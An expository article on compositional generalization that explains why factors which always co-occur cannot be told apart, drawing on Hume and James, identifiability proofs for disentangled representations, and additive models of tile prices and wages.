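# Compositional generalization and the separation of factors that never vary independently

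## The problem of properties that always occur together

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar properties correctly. For example, someone who has seen only red fire engines, but has seen green on other things, can still recognise a green fire engine. Researchers in machine learning, psychology and philosophy study this ability, and they all face the same problem. If two properties always occur together in a learner's experience, nothing in that experience shows which of the two a word or label goes with, or even that there are two of them. This problem does not depend on the learner's skill, so it applies to a child, a neural network, and a statistician with unlimited records.

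Take a world of coloured shapes, with two colours (red and blue) and two shapes (circle and square). Four kinds of object are conceivable, but the learner only ever meets red circles and blue squares. A teacher now introduces a new word, "dax", applying it to every red circle and withholding it from every blue square. "Dax" could mean red. It could just as well mean circle, or red and circular, or even red or circular. A million more examples would not help, because these meanings disagree only about objects that never turn up:

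| Meaning of "dax" | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle | Red square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | yes | no | no | yes |
| circle | yes | no | yes | no |
| red and circular | yes | no | no | no |
| red or circular | yes | no | yes | yes |

The four rows cover every way of filling in the last two columns, so the examples rule out no answer about the missing objects. The table also understates the problem, because it assumes the learner already treats colour and shape as separate properties. In a world of red circles and blue squares, a single property with two values is enough to describe every object.

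Now a blue circle arrives, with no label. It matches the squares in one way and the circles in another, so a learner that can register both matches has a reason to posit two properties where one used to do. It still has no idea what "dax" means. If the teacher then calls the blue circle a dax, "red" is out; if the teacher refuses, "circle" is out. (A refusal leaves both "red" and "red and circular" standing, and it takes a verdict on a red square to separate those.)

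The problem raises three questions: whether a learner can discover that there are two factors, whether it can tell which factor a label tracks, and what it will do with a combination it has never seen. Answering one does not settle the others. The unlabelled blue circle can help a learner discover the factors, but it doesn't show which one the label tracks. A learner that has worked out both the factors and the label's meaning from three kinds of object may still fail when asked to draw a red square, the combination it hasn't seen.

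*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls a training set like the one above "diagonal", because the combinations that occur lie along the diagonal of the grid. It calls a problem "underspecified" when several features each permit 100% accuracy on the training set. It concludes that a diagonal set does not determine which feature to use later, since that depends on the task a human picks for the model. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) turns the two steps of the blue circle example into a procedure. The procedure trains several classifiers to agree on the labelled examples and disagree on unlabelled ones, then requests labels for the points that best separate the classifiers. The unlabelled points must include something like a blue circle, because classifying by color and classifying by shape give the same results on red circles and blue squares.

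### Hume's globe and James's cold, wet things

David Hume discussed this problem in *Of Ideas, their Origin, Composition, Connexion, Abstraction, &c*, the opening part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He wanted to explain what scholastic philosophers meant by a "distinction of reason", a distinction between things that cannot exist apart, such as a body and its shape. This was especially difficult for him because he held that the imagination can separate whatever is different, yet nobody can picture the colour of a white marble globe without picturing some shape as well. He therefore had to explain how anyone comes to distinguish the colour from the shape.

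Hume argued that we learn to distinguish such properties by comparing objects. If we see only the white globe, we receive one impression, a white colour in a certain form, and cannot divide it. If we then see a globe of black marble and a white cube, we find "two separate resemblances" in what had seemed a single thing. We still think about the whole globe when we consider its colour or shape, but we attend to its likeness to the white cube for colour and to the black globe for shape. Hume thought that the mind would never have conceived of the distinction without such comparisons.

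Hume's three objects cover three of the four combinations of colour and shape, leaving out the black cube. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) analyses several training sets, one of which has this pattern. The set contains an anchor object and, for each property, one other object that differs from the anchor only in that property. With ten two-valued properties, it contains 11 of the 1,024 possible objects.

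*Hume, Distinctions of Reason, and Differential Resemblance* (Baxter, 2011) argues that Hume's account is contradictory. Hume takes inseparable things to be identical, so the globe's colour and shape are identical. But the globe resembles the white cube in colour and not in shape, so it both does and does not resemble the cube in the same respect. Baxter also reports Edmund Husserl's objection that telling the two resemblances apart would require a further distinction of reason among resemblances, and so on without end. Baxter rejects a third objection, that one must already have the abstract ideas to notice the resemblances. Hume's account is causal, and resemblances can make ideas cluster in the mind without anyone noticing them under a description.

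The contradiction damages Hume's metaphysics more than his claim about learning. Someone who accepts that colour and shape are two properties avoids the contradiction and can still hold that a white globe alone gives no grounds for telling them apart, though Baxter thinks there is some truth in Hume's refusal to count them as two things. The dependence on resemblance, however, applies to any learner, since the black globe doesn't help a learner that treats it as merely a third, unrelated object.

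A century and a half later, William James stated the negative half of this as a general principle in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He wrote that a total impression must be unanalysable if its "elements are never experienced apart". If all cold things were wet and all wet things cold, he thought it unlikely that we would distinguish coldness from wetness. If things grew hotter the higher they stood above the ground, we would need only one word for hot and high. He thought the feelings of focusing on a near object were a real case, because the eyes converge as their lenses adjust, and in ordinary use each distance brings the same pairing of the two. People can learn that such feelings have several causes and build theories about their composition, but he held that they can never separate them by introspection.

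Read strictly, the principle would rule out almost all analysis, because it requires meeting an element entirely alone, and even colour never appears without some extent. James saw this and relied on a weaker condition, the "law of dissociation by varying concomitants". Under this law, a quality that appears with one set of properties and then with another tends to become distinct from both. He borrowed his illustration from the philosopher James Martineau. A red ivory ball, seen for the first time, leaves an undivided impression. When a white ball replaces it, the colour becomes distinct, and when an egg replaces the white ball, the shape does. These are again three cells of a two-by-two grid, with the red egg missing, and each step changes one property, if we ignore the smaller differences between an egg and an ivory ball.

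James admitted that why this should happen was "a little of a mystery". The philosopher Herbert Spencer had suggested that the recurring element gains strength by repetition. James replied with the example of a boy who has seen only sloops and schooners, whose sails hang lengthwise. When the boy sees a square-rigged ship, he could single out "lengthwise" as a property that sails may lack, but he is far more likely to go home and talk about the sail that hung crosswise. Varied experience therefore makes a separation possible but doesn't determine what the learner will take from it. These arguments rest on introspection and imagined cases. Experiments came later, including studies of how children learn which part of an event a verb refers to.

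### Terms

A *factor* is a property that differs between examples. In the grid, the factors are colour and shape, and the values of colour are red and blue. Researchers also call a factor a "concept", "latent variable" or "factor of variation". The *support* is the set of combinations that can occur in the data, however rarely. It contains two cells in the diagonal world and three in Hume's. Two factors have *independent support* when every value of one can occur with every value of the other, which in the grid means that all four cells can occur. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) call this condition "factorized support" in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*.

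A *representation* is the set of numbers a model turns an input into. It is *disentangled* if each factor has its own part of the representation that the other factors do not affect, and *entangled* otherwise. Roth and colleagues give the most common version, a one-to-one correspondence between factors and dimensions. The order and scale of the dimensions do not matter.

The grid shows why this is hard to verify. Suppose one model encodes colour and then shape, with 0 for red or circle and 1 for blue or square, and another encodes colour twice. Both map a red circle to (0, 0) and a blue square to (1, 1), so their outputs are identical on every object in the diagonal world, though only the first model encodes shape. Their outputs differ on a blue circle, which the first maps to (1, 0) and the second to (1, 1). Factors are *identifiable* when unlimited data and the stated assumptions together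 determine them, up to harmless relabelling. Formal proofs show that observation alone seldom makes factors identifiable.

*Compositional generalization* means correctly handling new combinations of factor values, each of which the learner has seen in other combinations. Papers make this precise in different ways. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) requires that the training and test supports not overlap, so a small blue cube counts as a test case only if its probability in training was exactly zero. In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) require that a model that separates the factors on the training support also separate them on every recombination of the values found there. Uselis and colleagues set a stricter requirement. A classifier must be correct on every combination of factor values, and give each object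 the same probabilities, whichever permitted training set it learned from.

These stricter definitions matter because a model that succeeds on the support may still fail outside it. Brady and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each value of each factor occurs only once. If hue and size vary continuously and every hue comes with its own size, the examples trace a curve through the plane of possible combinations, leaving almost all of the plane empty. A model can separate hue and size along that curve and still produce nonsense off it, unless something restricts how factor values map to images.

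### Seldom apart and never apart

*Representation Learning* (2012), a widely read review, described the explanatory factors behind data as tending to change independently. Much of the work on disentanglement assumed this, but the assumption is often false. Roth and colleagues point out that cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand, and that yellow bananas outnumber red ones. But a cow on sand is only unlikely, which makes this a different kind of case from James's world, where nothing is cold without being wet.

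Suppose that 49% of objects are red circles, 49% are blue squares, 1% are blue circles and 1% are red squares. The correlation between colour and shape is 0.96, where 1 means that they always vary together. The support is still independent, because every combination of colour and shape can occur, and a learner with enough data will see many blue circles. If the blue circles and red squares are removed, the correlation rises only to 1, but no amount of data will contain a blue circle.

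A learner with limited data may be unable to distinguish properties that always occur together from properties that almost always do. A random sample of twenty objects from the 49/49/1/1 world has about a two in three chance of containing neither rare combination. A learner that takes "dax" to mean red when it means circle will be wrong about only 2% of objects, which may not be enough to correct it. Independent support therefore makes the two meanings distinguishable in principle, but a learner may still settle on the wrong one in practice. Independent support is also more than the labelling problem requires, since Hume's three cells are enough to distinguish colour from shape.

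Intervention may separate factors that ordinarily always occur together. James mentions people who practised with prism glasses, which change how far the eyes must converge without changing the focus of the eyes' lenses. Through this practice, they learned to feel convergence and focus separately.

### Three kinds of data

Suppose a woman keeps a diary of her headaches, and she always takes an aspirin and lies down together, never one without the other. The diary is *factual data*, meaning that it records what did happen, with one outcome for each occasion. She may find that her headaches clear faster on aspirin days, but she cannot tell from the diary whether the aspirin or the rest is responsible, because it contains no days when she did only one of the two.

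She could instead toss one coin to decide whether to take aspirin and another to decide whether to lie down, which would eventually fill all four cells. Data collected after deliberately setting or changing a factor is called *interventional data*. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) argues that such data can answer "What if I take aspirin, will my headache be cured?", while passive observation alone shows only which things occur together, however large the dataset.

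The word "alone" matters there, because Pearl also gives a formula for calculating the effect of an action from factual records, assuming that one recorded variable is the only common cause of the action and the outcome. If severity is that variable, the woman can compare aspirin and no aspirin among headaches of equal severity, then average over severities. But she needs records of headaches of each severity both with and without aspirin. To separate aspirin from rest in the same way, she would need days with one and not the other, and her diary has none.

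A *counterfactual* question concerns a single occasion, such as whether a woman's headache on Tuesday would have gone away if she hadn't taken aspirin. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) places such questions at a third level, "imagining", above seeing and doing. Even a perfect experiment leaves the question open, as *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) shows with an example that can be adapted to headaches. Suppose half of headaches clear within an hour with aspirin, and half clear within an hour without it. Aspirin might do nothing, in which case the same headaches would clear either way. Or it might cure exactly those that would have lingered and prolong those that would have cleared. Both explanations predict the same results for every randomized trial, but they give opposite answers about Tuesday. To decide between them from data alone, she would need to observe the same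 Tuesday both with and without aspirin.

A *counterfactual pair* is two examples that differ in one factor and agree in all others, such as a red circle and the same circle redrawn in blue. Such pairs are often easy to make with drawings, simulations and sentences, because whoever makes the example controls everything in it. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) applies the idea to robots that learn from demonstrations. The camera view often reveals which task is being demonstrated, so a robot's control program can fit the demonstrations while largely ignoring the spoken or written instruction. It may then repeat a familiar task when the instruction calls for a new one. The paper's counterfactual pairs keep the scene fixed and change the instruction, so the view alone no longer determines what the robot should do.

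## Proofs that observation alone does not fix the factors

The coloured shapes are hard to analyse because two of the four kinds never appear, but the factors would remain ambiguous even if all four were equally common. A learner could describe each object by its colour and shape, or by its colour and whether it is "matched", where red circles and blue squares are matched and the other two kinds are not. Half of the red objects and half of the blue ones are matched, so colour and matching vary independently, just as colour and shape do. A program that draws a red circle when given "red, matched" can produce the same stream of pictures as one that draws it when given "red, circle", so nothing in the unlabelled pictures favours either description.

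Unlabelled data may not be enough to recover factors, even when they vary fully independently, because a different set of independent factors would generate the same data. If the data never show one factor changing without the other, the two cannot be separated even with labels.

### What "identifiable" means

Statisticians call a model identifiable if different settings of its parameters always produce different distributions of data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate this with coins. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, enough tosses reveal it. But if a computer simulates the coin by drawing a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads when the number is positive, the probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. No number of tosses can then distinguish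 a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 from a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4. A better algorithm would not help, because the problem comes from the model and the kind of data.

In factor recovery, the unknowns are the distribution of the factors and the decoder, which turns factor values into an observation. The formal condition in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) is that any two models that generate the same distribution of observations must have the same factors, apart from order and scale. The condition therefore allows size to be replaced by its logarithm, but not by a mixture of size and hue.

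### Rotating independent factors

Let hue and size each run from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely and neither depending on the other. A decoder *f* draws an image from each pair of values. A rival pair of codes takes three steps to build:

1. Convert each factor to a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, by matching percentiles. A size of 0.84 exceeds 84% of sizes, so it becomes 1, which exceeds about 84% of the bell curve.
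2. Rotate the plane by 45 degrees, so that the pair (*a*, *b*) becomes ((*a* − *b*)/√2, (*a* + *b*)/√2).
3. Convert each of the two results back to the scale from 0 to 1, again by percentiles.

Three images with the same hue and different sizes come out like this:

| Hue and size | As Gaussians | After rotation | New codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.84 | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | 0.24, 0.76 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |
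| 0.50, 0.16 | 0, −1 | 0.71, −0.71 | 0.76, 0.24 |

Only the size changes down the table, yet both new codes change. The new codes still have the same joint distribution as hue and size. The density of two independent standard Gaussians is proportional to exp(−(*a*² + *b*²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the centre, and a rotation does not change that distance. The rotated values are therefore also independent standard Gaussians, and the last step turns them into independent, evenly spread codes.

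Together, the three steps form a map *T*. A second decoder, which first undoes *T* and then applies *f*, turns the codes (0.24, 0.76) into the same image that *f* produces from hue 0.50 and size 0.84. This decoder is smooth and invertible if *f* is, and it produces every image exactly as often as *f* does. It can also produce every combination of hue and size. But changing the size while keeping the hue fixed requires moving both codes together along a particular curve.

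Any other angle works too, except multiples of 90 degrees, which only swap the factors or reverse their scales. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999) that there are always infinitely many solutions if nothing limits the decoder, and showed how to construct families of them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues extended the argument in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) to any number of independent factors with a probability density. In place of the 45-degree rotation, they used a matrix that preserves distances and has no zero entries, so every new code depends on every original factor. A representation that is disentangled with respect to one of the two models is entangled with respect to the other, and a method cannot tell the models apart because it has only the images, which are the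 same for both. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that this holds even with infinite data, although simply copying the nearest neighbours' labels would succeed if that data were labelled.

An older construction, which Hyvärinen and colleagues trace to the mathematician Georges Darmois in 1952, makes it easier to see how weak a requirement independence is. For example, one can add each person's height and foot length, then find the percentile of their foot length among people with the same total. The percentile is evenly spread whatever the total, so the total and the percentile are independent. The same method works with almost any other combination of height and foot length in place of the total, so independence alone cannot identify the real factors.

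Observing every combination of the factors does not identify them either. Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan claimed in 2021 that independent support, meaning that every combination of the factors' values can occur, was enough to identify factors, given some technical conditions. Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues gave a counterexample in *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (2022). They spread two factors evenly over a square and twisted a disc at its centre, rotating each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre and shrinks to zero at the disc's edge. The points still fill the square evenly, but inside the disc each new coordinate mixes both factors. Wang and Jordan then added an assumption to their theorem. Independent support does help determine which of two known factors a label refers to, but here the learner has no labels and does not yet know the factors.

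### Why linear mixing can escape

The rotation argument works only if the model allows nonlinear decoders. Converting the factors to Gaussians and back is generally a nonlinear transformation, so the second decoder is generally nonlinear even if the original was linear (each measurement was a weighted sum of the factors). If the model allows only linear decoders, the only alternative codes are weighted sums of the original factors, and the independence assumption can rule these out.

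Suppose two factors are spread evenly over a square centered at zero. Rotating the square by 45 degrees without any conversion gives a diamond. When one coordinate of the diamond is at its maximum, the other must be zero, so the coordinates are no longer independent, and a learner that requires independence can reject them. Two independent Gaussian factors with equal variance instead form a round cloud of points, and rotating it does not change its distribution, so the learner cannot detect the rotation.

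Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof for factors with smooth densities. One can first rescale the data so that only a rotation remains unknown. With two factors *s*₁ and *s*₂, and *g*₁ and *g*₂ for the logarithms of their densities, rotated coordinates at angle θ are independent only if

cos θ · sin θ · (*g*₁″(*s*₁) − *g*₂″(*s*₂)) = 0

for all values of *s*₁ and *s*₂. Either the angle is a multiple of 90 degrees, which is harmless, or the two second derivatives are equal however *s*₁ and *s*₂ vary. In that case both must be constant, and a log density with a constant second derivative belongs to a Gaussian. So the rotation is identifiable unless both factors are Gaussian, and with more factors the method can tolerate one Gaussian among them. This is the basis of independent component analysis, which can recover separate signals from several recordings that mix them. Many image generators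 have neither protection. Their decoders are nonlinear, and as Hyvärinen and colleagues remark, their designers usually assume Gaussian codes as well.

### What 12,000 trained models did

Locatello and colleagues also tested six existing methods, all versions of the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE pairs two neural networks. An encoder compresses an image into a few noisy numbers, ten in this study, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises codes that depart from independent standard Gaussians. The six methods add or adjust penalties to try to separate the factors. The researchers trained each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds, on seven image data sets, for a total of 12,600 models. They used the same network architecture and optimiser throughout, and scored the models on six measures of disentanglement, all of which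 require access to the true factors.

On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. In many cases, a poor setting with a lucky seed scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky one.

This would matter less if users could recognise the lucky runs without labels. The researchers tried several scores that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, and found no clear link between these scores and disentanglement. They also tried reusing settings that had worked best elsewhere. Settings chosen on the same data set and the same measure did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9% when the measure was different too, close to the 50% expected by chance.

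The seed can have a large effect because some training runs get stuck, so a large effect alone is not evidence for the theorem. But a stuck run should have a poor reconstruction error or training objective, and these did not reliably identify the entangled models. This is consistent with separated and mixed codes reproducing the images about equally well. The study covered only VAEs and fixed the penalty strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better at other values. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* by Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), covered more than 14,000 models on eight data sets and reached the same conclusions. It also found that measures of disentanglement do not always agree.

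### Real decoders and learners are not arbitrary

Some of those models did separate the factors, and the theorem does not explain why. It covers arbitrary decoders, whereas real images come from particular processes and real learners are more likely to reach some solutions than others. Locatello and colleagues themselves concluded that success requires a learner biased towards certain solutions and data for which those solutions are correct.

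Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) identified such a bias in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*. The encoder of a standard VAE adds noise to each code separately, and they showed that this pushes the decoder towards local orthogonality. If an image is treated as a point whose coordinates are its pixel values, small changes to different codes tend to move it in perpendicular directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) similarly describes data by perpendicular directions of greatest variation. Because of this bias, a VAE may learn hue and size rather than rotated versions of them. If two effects on the image are perpendicular but differ in size, their sum and difference are not perpendicular, so the bias favours the original codes over the rotated ones. If the effects are equally large, their sum and difference are also perpendicular, and the bias favours neither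 pair.

The bias helps only when the data suit it. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, argued that the standard test sets happened to suit it. They altered each image slightly, preserving the true factors but changing the variance a little. The leading VAE methods then failed to disentangle the factors, while a method of another kind did as well as before. Their result considerably weakens the reply that VAEs work in practice, because the methods had been tested on favourable data. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) concludes more generally that the principal directions of the training data determine what a VAE disentangles, and notes that researchers have tested this almost entirely on synthetic images.

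Another reply is to assume a restricted class of decoders. Simon and colleagues prove that even dependent factors are identifiable if all combinations of their values can occur and the decoder is of a suitable kind in which different factors have perpendicular effects. In *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, Manring and Huang (2026) prove that factors are identifiable when the decoder is very smooth and the factors' densities have sharp kinks, because the conversion to Gaussians could not remove those kinks smoothly enough. They concede that over a bounded range their decoders can still come arbitrarily close to the rotated solutions, so a guarantee of exact recovery may be of little use with finite data.

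These results are consistent with the impossibility theorem, which applies when there are no such restrictions. The theorem does not establish which restrictions photographs or sentences satisfy, or how often an actual learner will learn a mixed code. It also assumes independent factors and unordered, unlabelled examples. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent factors but did not prove one. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that the order of observations in time can make factors identifiable.

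### When one factor is a function of the other

In the earlier case where every hue comes with its own size, hue *z*₁ runs from 0 (red) to 1 (violet), and size in centimetres is *z*₂ = *h*(*z*₁) = 1 + *z*₁, so red objects always measure 1 cm and violet ones 2 cm. The true decoder *f*(*z*₁, *z*₂) can produce any hue at any size. A model with a single factor *s* and the decoder *g*(*s*) = *f*(*s*, *h*(*s*)) produces the same images, equally often. The two models assign the same probability to any given data set, so more images cannot favour either. A preference for simpler models would favour the single-factor model, which has too few factors.

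Requiring the learner to use two factors does not help much. One decoder might draw the size that *z*₂ specifies. Another might ignore *z*₂ and always use 1 + *z*₁. A third might reverse the effect of *z*₂ and use 2(1 + *z*₁) − *z*₂. All three agree on every object in the data, but when the code specifies a red object of 1.5 cm, they draw it at 1.5 cm, 1 cm and 0.5 cm respectively. The rotated codes never caused such a disagreement, because their data already contained every combination of hue and size.

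The theorem of Locatello and colleagues does not cover this case, because it requires a density over the whole range of combinations, and here all the probability lies on a curve. Theorems about recovering factors often exclude this case by assumption. Simon and colleagues assume that every combination is possible. *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) allows factors to influence one another but assumes that their joint density is positive everywhere, which an exact functional link violates.

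Correlated factors can be hard to separate even when they do not always vary together. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) give the example of body height and foot length. A model that assumes independent codes and gives one to each factor will generate tall people with tiny feet far too often, so it will fit the data worse than a model with mixed codes. They proved that, when the true factors are dependent, a model with independent codes can match the data perfectly only if it is entangled. In one of their experiments, object size and viewing angle were strongly correlated. The best-scoring of 180 models had one code that followed the two as they changed together and another for the smaller departures from that pattern. As the correlation approaches perfection, those departures vanish and the second code becomes unnecessary.

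Dropping the assumption of independent codes removes this pressure but allows more sets of factors to fit the data. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a field. One can describe its position by two coordinates along the sides, or by its distance and direction from a fixed point. If the factors may depend on each other in any way, the distribution of positions gives no reason to prefer either description.

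If each image is labeled with its true hue and size, a learner can rule out the two rotated codes, because neither matches either label. Labels help much less when size is a function of hue, because the size label is then the same function of the hue label. For example, if size is always hue plus 1, a program that reads only the hue and adds 1 predicts every size label perfectly, just as a program that measures the object would. Having two columns of labels also doesn't show that there are two properties, since a table of temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit has two columns but records only one property.

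## How much variation in factual data is enough

A learner cannot separate hue from size when one is an exact function of the other. Most pairs of properties allow some exceptions, though, so it matters which exceptions a learner needs and how many.

Suppose two factors have two equally common values each, and code red and circle as +1, blue and square as −1. The correlation *r* is then the probability that the two codes match minus the probability that they differ. These probabilities add up to 1, so the mismatched objects (blue circles and red squares) have a total probability of (1 − *r*)/2. At a correlation of 0.98, that is 1 object in 100, and a sample of 100 objects will contain no mismatch about 37% of the time, since 0.99 to the power of 100 is about 0.37. Stronger correlations call for larger samples:

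| Correlation | Mismatched objects | Sample needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 0.98 | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 0.998 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 | none | no sample is large enough |

One blue circle is of little use to a learner if its measurements are noisy. In ordinary least-squares regression, estimating the separate effects of two properties to a given precision takes 1/(1 − *r*²) times as many examples as it would if they were uncorrelated, where *r* is the correlation between them. That is about 25 times as many when *r* is 0.98 and 250 times as many when it is 0.998. More data from the same source can therefore make up for some combinations being rare, but not for their being absent.

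When each factor has many values, a learner can sometimes infer what unseen combinations would be like even when most combinations are absent from the data. To do this, it needs an assumption about how the factors combine, the simplest being that their effects add.

### Filling in a table of sums

Suppose a shop prices its tiles by adding a charge for colour to a charge for shape. The charges are 0, 2 and 5 for red, green and blue, and 1, 4 and 6 for circles, squares and triangles. A customer knows that each price is a sum but doesn't know the charges.

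| | Circle | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Green | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Blue | 6 | 9 | 11 |

If the shop stocks only the diagonal (red circles, green squares and blue triangles), the customer sees prices of 1, 6 and 11. These prices fit a shop where colour is free and the three shapes cost 1, 6 and 11, which would make a green triangle cost 11. They also fit a shop where shape is free and the three colours cost 1, 6 and 11, which would make it cost 6. The true price is 8. Six unknown charges and three known prices leave three degrees of freedom. One doesn't matter, because raising every colour charge by 1 and lowering every shape charge by 1 changes no price. The other two affect the prices of the missing tiles.

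Now suppose the shop stocks the first row and the first column, which makes five tiles. A green circle costs 2 more than a red circle, so a green triangle must cost 2 more than a red triangle. The customer can calculate the green triangle's price as 3 + 6 − 1 = 8 and find the other three missing prices the same way.

Five prices are not always enough. If the shop stocks red and green circles, red and green squares, and blue triangles, the customer cannot work out the price of a blue circle, because blue and triangle appear only with each other. The stock can be represented as a graph with a node for each colour and each shape, and a link between a colour and a shape if the shop stocks that combination. The known prices determine all the missing ones exactly when this graph is connected, meaning that every node can be reached from every other along the links.

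Both directions of this rule have short proofs. If a path leads from a colour to a shape, alternately adding and subtracting the prices along it cancels every charge except the two at its ends, which add up to the price of that tile. Suppose the shop sells red circles for 1, red squares for 4, green squares for 6, green triangles for 8 and blue triangles for 11. The path from blue to circle gives 11 − 8 + 6 − 4 + 1 = 6, the price of a blue circle. If the graph falls into separate pieces, we can raise all the colour charges in one piece by any amount and lower its shape charges by the same amount. This changes the price of any tile that would join that piece to another but leaves every known price the same, so the known prices cannot determine the price of such a tile.

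A connected graph with n nodes needs at least n − 1 links. A graph of 100 colours and 100 shapes has 200 nodes, so 199 well-chosen prices can determine all 10,000.

Any three of the four red and blue circles and squares form a connected graph, yet three verdicts on the word "dax" could not always separate "red" from "red and circular". A connected graph is enough for prices because prices add. If scores for "dax" also add, and are 1 for a red circle and 0 for a blue circle or a blue square, a red square must score 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which rules out "red and circular". The learner must also see the scores themselves. If it hears only "yes" or "no", depending on whether the score exceeds 1.5, red and circle might contribute 1 each, and "red and circular" is possible again.

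The rule also assumes that the learner knows the colour and shape of every tile, so it concerns what a learner can do with new combinations after discovering the factors.

### Workers who change employers

Statisticians who plan experiments call a layout with this property a connected design. Labour economists meet the same problem when they ask whether high wages come from the worker or the firm. Their standard model, called AKM after John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis, adds a worker effect to a firm effect. *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data* (2016) applies the same structure to students and teachers, where two teachers are linked if they have taught the same student.

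If the people at a firm have never worked anywhere else, its high wages could reflect able workers or a generous employer. Workers who move between firms make the firms comparable. *A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (2026) describes how to find a connected set by starting with one worker, adding every firm where that person has worked, adding everyone who has worked at those firms, and repeating until the set stops growing. In many applications, the largest connected set contains most workers and most medium-sized and large firms, but leaves out some small ones. *Ridge Estimation of High Dimensional Two-Way Fixed Effect Regression* (2026) shows that each connected set needs its own arbitrary convention, such as setting one effect to zero. The tile shop's diagonal has three connected sets, so it left three numbers free.

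Real wages are noisy, so a graph can be connected and still give poor estimates. If only one person has worked in both halves of an economy, an unusually bad year for that person distorts every comparison between the halves. *Leave-out estimation of variance components* (2018) excludes such cases by requiring the graph to stay connected when any one worker is removed. Long paths are also less reliable than short ones. If each tile price contained an independent error, the route to the blue circle would accumulate five errors because it uses five prices, while the route to the green triangle would accumulate three.

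### When the factors interact

Suppose the shop adds a surcharge equal to half the product of the colour charge and the shape charge. A green triangle now costs 2 + 6 + 6 = 14. Red tiles cost the same as before because the charge for red is 0, but a green circle now costs 4 and a blue circle costs 8.5. A customer who sees only the first row and first column, and still assumes that charges add, will expect a green triangle to cost 4 + 6 − 1 = 9. The customer cannot detect this mistake from the five known prices, because any five prices in that pattern fit some set of additive charges.

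In *Complementarities in Sparse Two-Sided Interaction Models*, Crippa (2025) studies this kind of surcharge, which the statistician John Tukey introduced in 1949. The price is θ = α + ψ + βαψ, where α and ψ are the two charges and β sets the strength of their interaction. If β is zero, the price is the sum of the two charges. One more price can determine β if it completes a cycle of four links, as the green square's price does by joining red, circle, green and square.

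The calculation is easier after rewriting the model as 1 + βθ = (1 + βα)(1 + βψ). Because each side of this equation is a product, prices at opposite corners of the two-by-two block must satisfy

(1 + β·θ(red circle))(1 + β·θ(green square)) = (1 + β·θ(red square))(1 + β·θ(green circle)).

The red circle costs 1, the green square 10, and the other two 4 each, so (1 + β)(1 + 10β) = (1 + 4β)². This simplifies to 3β = 6β², so β is either 0 or 0.5. It can't be 0, because additive charges would require 1 + 10 to equal 4 + 4. The customer can now use β = 0.5 to find the price of the green triangle. Its value of 1 + βθ is 3 × 4/1.5 = 8, which gives the correct price of 14.

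Crippa proves that a four-link cycle is enough to identify β in this model if the charges vary enough within the cycle, and that connectedness then identifies everything else. In wage data, such a cycle consists of two workers who have both worked at the same two firms, and Crippa finds that these cycles can be plentiful. Identifying more flexible interactions requires patterns of job moves that rarely occur. In the extreme case, every combination has its own surcharge, and a price can be learned only by observing it.

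The cycles also allow a test of whether effects add. Economists have often inferred additivity when a model that gives each combination its own effect fits only slightly better than the additive model, but Crippa cites earlier work showing that this inference can mislead. When Crippa applied the cycle-based test to managers of World Bank projects, the interaction was negative, meaning that capable managers added more in countries where projects tended to do worse. An additive model assumes that a manager adds the same amount everywhere. Crippa points out that researchers can check which combinations their data contain, but have to assume something about how the factors combine.

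### More than two factors, and images

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, extend the condition for additive scores to any number of factors. They write each combination as a list of zeros and ones, with one place for every possible value. Their main example is Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the factors are the type of bird and the background. In the order waterbird, landbird, water, land, a waterbird on land is (1, 0, 0, 1). If this combination is missing from the training data, the other three can still produce its list:

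(0, 1, 0, 1) − (0, 1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 0, 1)

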